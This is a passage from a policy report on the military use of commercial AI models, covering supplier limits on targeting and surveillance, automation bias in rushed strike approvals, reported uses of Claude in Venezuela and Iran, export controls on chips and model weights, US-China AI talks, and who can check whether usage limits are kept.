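| Fuse | Model may act | Model may act | Depends on the purpose of the map |
| Identify | Model may act | Model may act | Forbidden |
| Rank | Model may act | Model may act | Forbidden |
| Recommend | Model may act | Model may act | Forbidden |
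| Approve | Model may act if law and policy allow it | Person only | Person only |
| Strike | Model may act if law and policy allow it | Model may carry out the approved attack | Model may guide a weapon to a target that people chose |

The middle rule is close to Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI's clause is looser because it applies only where an existing rule requires human control. No known military terms from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google include the strictest rule.

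That rule would remove the model from most of the cycle, including checks that could protect civilians. For example, a model that compares a target file with recent photographs might detect a playground. A supplier that forbids all help with targeting would have to write an exception to allow such checks.

### Approval in seconds

Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The distinction matters less when the person approving a strike has almost no time to think.

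In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, roughly a hundredfold gain per person. Part of that gain requires no loss of human judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. By his figures, software that did all the gathering would let each analyst handle about 33 times as many targets without thinking less about each one. The rest of the gain suggests that people also thought less about each target, or that the software took over some of the analysis.

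Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour on accepting or rejecting targets, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. At that rate, one person making every decision would have 3.6 seconds per decision, while twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds.

If an officer has ten seconds to review a target, they can see that the yellow box surrounds a vehicle and press a button, but they cannot find out when the satellite took the photograph, whether families live next door, or whether the probable deaths would be excessive for one launcher. The officer's approval would still satisfy the supplier's rule. A stricter contract could limit the number of targets per reviewer, or require the reviewer to consult a source that the model did not supply.

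People also tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, which *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) calls automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured this bias in a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it missed about 3 per cent. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

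Studies of students in a simulator are weak evidence about officers in a war, and newer results are mixed. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. But the same people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy there was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. That is sensible for fact-checking, but in targeting it would remove the person from exactly the cases that a human-approval rule is meant to cover.

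Soldiers may be more vulnerable to this bias than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, suggests that pressure to decide quickly could lead officers to delegate to systems they know introduce errors. In a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, respondents' familiarity with AI strongly affected how they used it in national security scenarios. Training might therefore reduce the bias, but officers would still need time to look at the evidence.

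### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. On 13 February The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Two unnamed sources gave Axios the same account (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026), though they may have been the Journal's sources too.

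It is much less clear what Claude did. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) mentions reports that AI-enabled targeting helped with the bombing of sites in Caracas. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation. Claude might have chosen aim points or summarised Spanish documents, and only the first would be close to a red line. Even then, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not apply if people approved the attacks.

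The court record supports part of the story. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The lawsuit includes a similar complaint about an executive's comment to a software supplier, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California does not name the operation in describing the incident. Claude was therefore probably involved in the raid, but its task is unknown.

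The evidence from Iran is stronger. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Stanley told Congress that Maven and a second data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. He also credited them with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described a similar gain in speed and promised that humans would always make the final decisions, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any AI system. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN, 2026).

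None of these officials mentioned Claude, but other sources describe its role. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, concludes that Anthropic had until then powered Maven's language-model functions. Multiple unnamed sources told Lyngaas that AI tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Claude was therefore very likely part of the software used in the campaign, but nobody has publicly connected its output to a particular strike.

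US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This average is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked in parallel and had presumably prepared some of the targets beforehand. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling the time operators have for review "exceedingly small".

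### The school at Minab

One of the strikes on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts it at 175 or more. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its investigation's findings. Most public information comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

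According to those officials, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls and separate entrances later divided it from the compound, and satellite images showed a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* explains that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

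Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This is the first kind of error in the flight experiment, in which people miss a problem because the aid gives no warning. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was to blame. The company has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

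The officials also blamed decisions unrelated to software. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff had condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had suffered cuts, reviewed the site. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* held people responsible. Crootof blames the institution, and recalls US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

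These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People made the mistakes, and one was trusting a tool to do a check it had not been built for. Nothing published shows that AI chose the school or that Claude handled the file. But a ban on autonomous targeting would still have allowed the strike if Claude had recommended it and an officer had approved it.

### When analysis becomes surveillance

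Surveillance is a gradual process with no single moment like the approval of a strike, so a rule on it has to draw a line somewhere along the way. Suppose an agency looking for a foreign spy in an American city buys a month of location data from phone apps, which covers a million phones but doesn't include names. American agencies already buy such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate in 2021 that it did so without warrants, and that its staff had searched the American records five times in two and a half years.

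Next, a model links the data to other records. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there, and a property register supplies the name. Removing names from location data protects people very little. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places could single out 95 per cent of them.

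The agency can now ask which phones were near a known spy's flat on three particular evenings. That search starts with a suspect and returns a handful of people. The agency can also ask who in the city behaves like a spy, which requires the model to examine all one million people, almost all of whom have done nothing suspicious. Both searches use the same data and model, and each takes a one-sentence prompt.

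Compiling profiles of a million people used to be impractical. If each profile takes an analyst an hour, the job requires 500 analysts a year of work each. If a model needs ten seconds per profile and an agency runs 1,000 copies, the job takes less than three hours. This change is behind Anthropic's warning that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance.

A supplier could draw the line when an agency buys the data, when it links the data to names, or when an officer reads a profile. A line at the purchase would rule out the narrow search for the spy's contacts, and a line at the officer's reading would come after the agency had built a file on everyone. Linking is the best place to draw it, because an agency can search the unnamed data first and attach names only to the few phones that match. Analysis becomes monitoring of a population when the agency names and profiles people before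 it has a reason to suspect them, and more clearly so when it keeps the profiles up to date.

Neither Anthropic's prohibition nor OpenAI's protects people abroad, where the same linking is an ordinary military service. Stanley reported that Maven's teams met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours, but did not say what the data were. Records that an agency could not use to watch an American city may therefore help find targets in a foreign one. Microsoft did apply a limit that protected foreigners in 2025, when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit over the surveillance of Palestinians.

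### Reliability and principle

One argument for limiting autonomous targeting is that current models make too many mistakes. Another is that a machine should not decide to kill someone, however accurate it is. Anthropic has relied mainly on the first argument. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei said some uses were outside what "today's technology can safely and reliably do".

Many officers share this concern. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but only if people are confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", Sentinel Colorado reported. Suppliers and officers can agree to examine test results even when they disagree on other questions.

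The tests would have to be demanding. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* realistic trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a model wrongly identifies fewer than one target in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Even that error rate could mean 13 wrong strikes in a campaign of 13,000. The trials would also have to resemble the war, where conditions can change soon after testing, for example if the enemy changes its camouflage. According to Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. These figures illustrate how much conditions matter, but they are old and concern computer vision, so they are weak evidence about a current language model.

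A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths either. If a system halved the rate but let commanders strike ten times as many targets, the number of wrong strikes would rise fivefold. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that a military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse if it does not assess the effects of its operations.

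The reliability argument also becomes harder for a supplier to make as its customer gathers evidence from real operations. Anthropic cannot see how Claude performs when the department uses it, while the department has operational data that, according to Stanley, "no private actor can replicate". Over time, the customer becomes better placed than the supplier to judge whether the model is ready. The supplier would then have to accept the customer's results or find another reason for its limit.

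The argument from principle avoids this problem because no test result can refute it. The usual version is that somebody must weigh the lives at stake and answer for the decision. Experts who spoke to Lyngaas held that armed forces should never hand over the judgment of how much civilian harm is acceptable. The main objection is that if a machine killed fewer civilians than tired and frightened soldiers do, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

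Anyone who accepts the principle should also be troubled by approval in ten seconds. An officer who has no time to consider the village next to the launcher has not weighed anyone's life, and a rule that requires only a button press does not change that. Anthropic's terms allowed rushed decision support, which the principle would limit. Reliability is a better ground for a supplier's present limit, since a supplier knows its own model but has no special authority on the ethics of killing. A limit based on reliability should state which tests would end it and who would run them, because otherwise the two sides will disagree about whether the model has passed.

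By contrast, Anthropic's larger objection to mass surveillance, that it can undermine democratic values, becomes stronger as models improve, because an accurate profile of every citizen gives a government more power than a faulty one. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more about Americans than a user intended, which better models could solve.

### Google and the drone swarm

Google has drawn its line elsewhere. On 11 February 2026 it told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that internal records showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. The withdrawal became public in April, on the same day as Google's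 classified Gemini deal.

Google refused to help build the drone swarm but sold its Gemini model, the same distinction that the interviewee in Bowne's study made between cars and tanks. An integrator with access to Gemini could still try to use it to turn a spoken order into drone instructions, and the main contractual obstacle would be the weak wording on intended use. The refusal keeps Google's engineers from designing and testing the swarm, which may slow the work and matters to employees who object to it. The Pentagon continued without Google, and in May Stanley listed Swarm Forge, a programme for semi-autonomous swarms, among the projects his office was testing.

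## Export licences and AI safety diplomacy

So far, most military customers for AI have been the developers' own governments. When a foreign military wants to buy a system, the seller's government can forbid the sale or attach conditions to it. An exporter that breaks a licence condition breaks the law, so a safety commitment in a licence would be harder to ignore than one in a usage policy. But governments built their licensing systems for goods such as machine tools and missile parts, and use them mainly to keep technology from rivals.

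### How a government controls a foreign sale

Governments usually decide which exports need a licence by using a list of controlled items. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations. In the European Union, member states license weapons exports under national law and dual-use exports under an EU-wide law, Regulation 2021/821, which lists the items in an annex. A general-purpose model would normally count as dual-use, because its developer did not design it for a weapon.

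No list can name every item useful to an army, so the EU and American systems both have catch-all rules. These cover an unlisted item if the exporter knows that the buyer has a forbidden purpose, or if the authorities have warned the exporter of one. Article 4 of the EU regulation applies to military end use only if the destination is under an arms embargo, and it defines that use mostly as making, testing and maintaining military equipment. A model that ranks an army's targets does none of these, so Article 4 might not cover it. The American rule also covers items that support the operation of military equipment, but for China it has applied only to a list of named items. A separate American rule on foreign military intelligence is much broader.

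China restricts sales to armed forces too. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A separate ban on exports to US military users stayed in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). With a licence, exporters can sell Chinese gallium for use in American phone chargers, but not in military radar.

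Before granting a licence, officials often require an end-user certificate, in which the buyer names the final user and purpose and promises not to pass the item on without permission. They can then add conditions, such as a limit on quantity or a duty to report deliveries. The last step is end-use monitoring, in which the exporting state checks whether the buyer has kept its promises.

Few export controls apply to sales of AI to allied armed forces. An American developer that gave the British or Japanese armed forces access to a hosted model would generally not need an export licence, so no licensing official would ask whether the sale was consistent with the developer's safety commitments.

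### Chips, model weights and remote access

Export rules work best for chips, because only a few companies make them and they can't be copied as easily as software. BIS can also measure a chip's performance. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800.

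Model weights are harder to control because they are a file. Both systems treat sending software or technology abroad electronically as an export, but neither list currently has an entry for model weights. Both also largely exempt material that anyone can obtain, so publishing a model's weights frees it from most controls, however capable it is.

With remote access, only prompts and answers cross the border. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. The EU regulation covers making software available electronically to people outside the Union, but someone who only receives a model's answers has not received the software. The regulation's rules on technical assistance might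 apply if the answers helped with a forbidden military use. In either system, an answer could itself be controlled technology, for instance if it contained a detailed missile design.

On 19 November 2026 BIS closed part of this gap. Under its new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This threshold equals about 760 H200 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). BIS counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, so splitting a customer's work between them doesn't avoid the threshold.

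The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer a year after buying its chips, it needs authorisation then, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a centre won't supply information about its customers, BIS will presume that the centre's supplier knows of a forbidden use.

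Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that, according to its preamble, the rule extends to data centres whose customers train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. This is the most important detail for AI developers, because a developer in a third country that rents chips and sells access to its model in China could bring the data centre it uses within the rule, even if no Chinese company uses the chips directly.

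The same rules apply to military and civilian Chinese customers, so a bank and a missile designer count equally towards the threshold. The one exception is for systems that only recommend products or content to consumers. BIS probably had little choice, because a data centre can find out who owns its customer much more easily than what the customer is computing. As a result, the rules distinguish between countries but do little to separate military from civilian use.

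The rule may also go beyond what the law behind it allows. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the agency power over cloud access, and that Congress has not passed the bill. The table compares the two systems.

| | US Export Administration Regulations | EU Regulation 2021/821 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Listed, with licences depending on destination, buyer's headquarters and use | Some listed; catch-all for military end use in embargoed countries |
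| Closed model weights | No specific entry since November 2026; bans on certain users still apply | No specific entry; catch-all might apply |
| Open model weights | Generally outside the regulations once published | Generally outside the list |
| Renting chips remotely | Licence above 12 million TPP for Chinese and some other companies | No specific rule |
| Using a hosted model | Mostly treated as a service, though the new rule may apply to the data centre | Unclear; rules on technical assistance might apply |

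### American policy since January 2025

The US government briefly had a rule on model weights. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. The rule also added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the control list. The law firm Steptoe described this as the first export control on model weights.

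Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, argued that the rule would keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" and warned that bureaucracy would squander America's lead, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS formally withdrew it only when it issued the new rule in November 2026. For those eighteen months, the control on weights remained in the regulations, but officials had orders not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about which related guidance was still valid.

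The dropped 2025 control on model weights would have made little difference to most commercial sales, because developers of closed models rarely hand over the weights. It would have mattered more for military sales, because a foreign defence ministry that wants to run a model on its own isolated network needs a copy. The 2025 rule would have required a licence for that copy unless the buyer came from a closely allied country. A developer that sold a copy to a less trusted government today would face fewer questions from BIS.

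The Trump administration's other aim is to sell more American AI abroad. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of chips, data centres, models and applications and can offer government help with financing. The program is meant to keep countries from depending on Chinese products by getting them to build on American ones. BIS (2026) stated both aims when it announced the November rule, committing the government to global adoption of American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from adversaries.

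The US has alternately loosened and tightened its export policy towards China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, although the company had more advanced chips by then. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and remarked on a "paucity of orders". He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. If he is right, the licence gives Washington less influence over Chinese AI than the licence's supporters hoped.

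In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The 2026 rule added a licence requirement for the Emirates but exempted deals that involve only preapproved entities. It also introduced licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers diversion from them a particular risk.

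### Safety conditions in licences

No published American licence terms or export packages appear to require the buyer to adopt an AI safety commitment. The nearest equivalents are security requirements, which protect against theft and diversion. Approval for the Gulf sales depended on security and reporting requirements. For H200 sales to China, BIS asked for independent testing of the chip's performance, but not of any model that would run on it. Trump's order on export packages requires measures to secure the models and compliance with export controls. It doesn't require anyone to test the models for dangerous capabilities, or to stop a buyer's army from using them to choose targets.

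Security conditions help with safety because a thief could strip a stolen model of its safeguards. But they protect against people other than the customer, while a red line restricts the customer itself. Some licences might contain stricter terms that aren't public, since the US government keeps individual licences confidential.

Officials could add safety terms to export licences. BIS will review applications under the data-centre rule case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A licence might require the buyer to test large models before release, report serious incidents, or keep the chips out of weapons that select their own targets. The usual objection is that the buyer would go to a supplier with fewer conditions or download an open model, which is a good reason not to demand much for products that are easy to replace. The objection is weaker for the best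 chips, which have few substitutes and which Gulf buyers accepted even with reporting duties attached. A more awkward problem is that Washington would be asking foreign armies to accept limits that it has told its own suppliers to remove.

### What inspectors found

The United States runs two programmes to check how foreign buyers use American weapons. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers sales by private companies, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers sales by the government. These programmes are the best available evidence of how well a rich government with trained inspectors can enforce a buyer's promises, though neither monitors AI models.

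Blue Lantern officials check foreign buyers before licensing, between licensing and shipment, and after delivery. Slightly less than a third of the cases they closed in the 2025 financial year had an unfavourable result, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The proportion was about the same four years earlier. Officials choose suspicious transactions to check, and an unfavourable result may only mean that they could not confirm who placed the order, so these figures don't mean that a third of American arms exports are diverted.

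The record on handling suspected violations is poorer. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 incidents in February 2025. The State Department, which is responsible for investigating, had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. The law requires the department to report any substantial violation that may have occurred. Some of the 150 incidents were no doubt trivial, but GAO found that the department could not show it had assessed most of the known incidents against that standard. According to The Intercept (2025), Pentagon staff abroad told the auditors that they used "professional judgment" to decide what to pass on.

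The war in Ukraine severely tested Golden Sentry. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive equipment there, a category that includes Javelin missiles and night-vision devices. An overdue inventory doesn't prove that anything is missing, and it is hard for inspectors to visit a front line on schedule. Later reviews found that monitoring improved markedly after the United States added staff and expanded its checks, according to The Intercept. Monitoring physical goods can work reasonably well when a government pays for it and the buyer cooperates.

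Much less of this would work for software. An officer who inspects a night-vision device reads its serial number, checks the seal on its container and confirms that it is in the right storeroom. The closest equivalent for a model would be a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Any change to the file changes the code, so a matching hash would confirm that the army still had the licensed version, but it would not reveal a second copy. If the army had fine-tuned the model, the hash would be different and the officer would have nothing to compare it with.

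Counting also reveals the use of some weapons, such as missiles, which can be fired only once. An AI model, however, can rank 10,000 targets and still look exactly as it did on delivery. Chips are easier to inspect than models because they have serial numbers and stay in racks, but an inspector who finds every chip in place still doesn't know what they have been computing.

Hosted access could allow much better monitoring than storeroom inspections, but few armies would let a foreign company read their prompts about anything sensitive. Exporters can therefore expect the best evidence about routine office work, which is the use they least need to monitor.

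### Arms control talks and the Taiwan dispute

A government can impose terms on a buyer through export licences, but it has to negotiate with a rival. On 17 July 2024 China announced that it had suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had resumed only the previous November. Both countries lost a channel for discussing nuclear risk, and the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan.

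China still dealt with the United States on some questions about AI and weapons. The two governments held their first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, though they held no second one while Biden was in office. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Beijing evidently found a one-sentence agreement between leaders easier to accept than regular talks about its growing arsenal. Taiwan may have been partly a convenient reason to leave those talks, from which China expected little.

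### The dialogue of September 2026

The next formal talks on AI were part of trade negotiations. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that China and the United States had set up an AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, and had already held a first session. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed that they also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

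Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange warnings about incidents, as well as best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese publication Caixin that the talks next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

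In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that for the incident channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought they might notify each other if, for example, an AI agent broke into systems in the other country. Incidents with military models would be the hardest to include, because a report could reveal what the model can do and where the army uses it.

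The chip dispute soon tested the dialogue. BIS released its data-centre rule as Trump was travelling to China, and Beijing objected. But on 19 November in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. He also pressed Trump on Taiwan at the meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over chips. Five days after the meeting, the ministry instead extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

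On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. In one interview he said both that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" and, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would allow a president to order a bombing campaign and then leave drones to pick each target, so it is weaker than Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Global Times' report of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no agreement about military operations, so for now the understanding is best treated as an American account of what was discussed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check compliance.

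The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither side appears to have published results from it by early December.

### Should AI safety talks depend on arms and chips?

Supporters of separate talks can point out that accidents harm both countries whoever is ahead. An incident channel is most valuable when relations are bad, which is also when a government is most tempted to cut it off in protest. Bessent defended the military understanding on similar grounds, saying that it had "nothing to do with competition". The 2024 suspension supports this view, since China gave up talks on nuclear risk and got no change in arms sales. Cold War history also supports it. Richard Nixon signed the first strategic arms limitation agreement in Moscow in May 1972, weeks after mining the North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet supply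 ships used.

Military contacts between the US and China suggest that separation is possible in practice. Officials from both armed forces met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The second meeting began two days after BIS released the chip rule.

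One argument for linking export licences to AI safety talks is that licences give Washington leverage. China wants chips more than it wants American advice on testing models, so Washington could offer easier licences in return for testing that outsiders can verify. The two subjects also overlap. Governments cannot say much about human control of military AI without discussing the weapons they are building, and talks that avoid those weapons may give an impression of restraint while both sides arm. But leverage works only if the other side needs what is on offer, and the few Chinese orders for the H200 suggest that China is willing to do without that chip. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks that September's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

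The AI dialogue is less separate than Bessent's remarks imply. He leads it, and BIS announced that his department had helped write the chip rule. The dialogue is also part of the trade negotiations, whose truce expires on 10 January 2027. This gives both sides a reason to keep talking while they want a trade deal, but puts the AI talks at risk if the deal fails. The dialogue's survival after a chip rule also doesn't show that it would survive a large arms sale to Taiwan, the issue over which China walked out in 2024.

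The channel for reporting AI incidents would be safer outside the trade negotiations, with technical staff keeping it open during disputes. Limits on military AI are different because each side would give up something it might want in a war, and would probably ask for something in return. Negotiators could reasonably discuss those limits alongside chips and weapons, as long as a breakdown in the talks did not also close the incident channel.

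## Checking whether the limits are kept

A supplier can respond to a breach only if somebody notices it, and when the customer is an army, few people can see all the evidence. The developer knows which version of the model it delivered, the cloud provider knows when the customer used it, and the unit that used it knows why.

### Who can see what

The table shows the access that each possible checker normally has when the US military runs a commercial model on a classified network. Contracts can widen or narrow that access.

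| Checker | Is this the agreed model, with its safeguards? | Is anyone using it for mass surveillance? | Do weapons attack without a person's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows what it delivered; can watch for later changes only if it runs the model | Sees prompts only if it hosts the model or the government shares them | Rarely, because approval happens outside the model |
| Cloud host | Yes, for the copy on its servers | Sees when and how much the customer uses the model; sees content only if the contract allows | No |
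| Integrator | Usually | Knows which databases its software searches | Often, if it built the approval screen |
| Military testers | Yes, before use begins | Little, since they mostly test performance | In trials, but not in daily operations |
| Inspectors general | Yes, on request | Yes, but usually long afterwards | Yes, but usually long afterwards |
| Congress | Through briefings | Mostly what the department reports | Mostly what the department reports |
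| Outside auditors | From the developer's records | Only with clearances and the government's consent | Only with clearances and the government's consent |
| Journalists | Seldom | Through leaks | Through leaks and evidence from the site of an attack |

A developer that does not host its model can know little about how it is used. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, describes Dario Amodei's response to questions about Claude's possible role in the Minab school strike. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or even Claude Gov's risk scores, so he was presumably relying on the government's word that a human had decided.

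A developer can ask its integrator instead, but the integrator may report the question to the military. Palantir told the Pentagon that Anthropic had asked about the raid in Venezuela, according to a report in The Hill relayed by Fortune (2026). If that account is right, Anthropic's question led to a complaint against it. An integrator usually has the best view of daily use, because it connects the databases and may record who approved a target and when, but it also depends on the military for revenue. A developer that wants answers should write into its contract with the integrator which questions the integrator must answer.

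Cloud hosts can confirm that the right safeguards are running, but someone has to make sure the hosts do this. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, describes this work for commercial models in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's staff had to work with the partners that serve its models on other platforms to get the same classifiers running there. They also had to decide on customers' requests for exemptions. On a classified network, they would need the government's permission to do the same.

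Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments, can demand documents and interview officers. They could compare a supplier's contract with what a unit did, if they knew about the contract and chose to look. The secretary of war can block an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general that involves operational plans or intelligence, if he considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress.

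Members of Congress can ask questions too, though a single senator cannot compel an answer. On 16 March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth demanding details of xAI's access to classified networks, citing dangerous and antisemitic output from its Grok model. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Pentagon official confirmed that the department had onboarded Grok but was not yet using it. The public learned nothing from this about the limits on the model. A committee can issue subpoenas and hold hearings in secret, but its staff must first know what to ask for.

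Much of the public evidence about military use of commercial models comes from journalists. Their reporting also led to an outside review, after which Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli unit. But journalists depend on insiders, who are more likely to come forward about a famous raid or a bombed school than about months of quiet database searches. Press coverage is therefore a poor guide to how often breaches happen.

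### What classification removes

To read classified material, a person needs both a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. A cleared auditor examining one system therefore cannot browse the records of another to check for the same problem.

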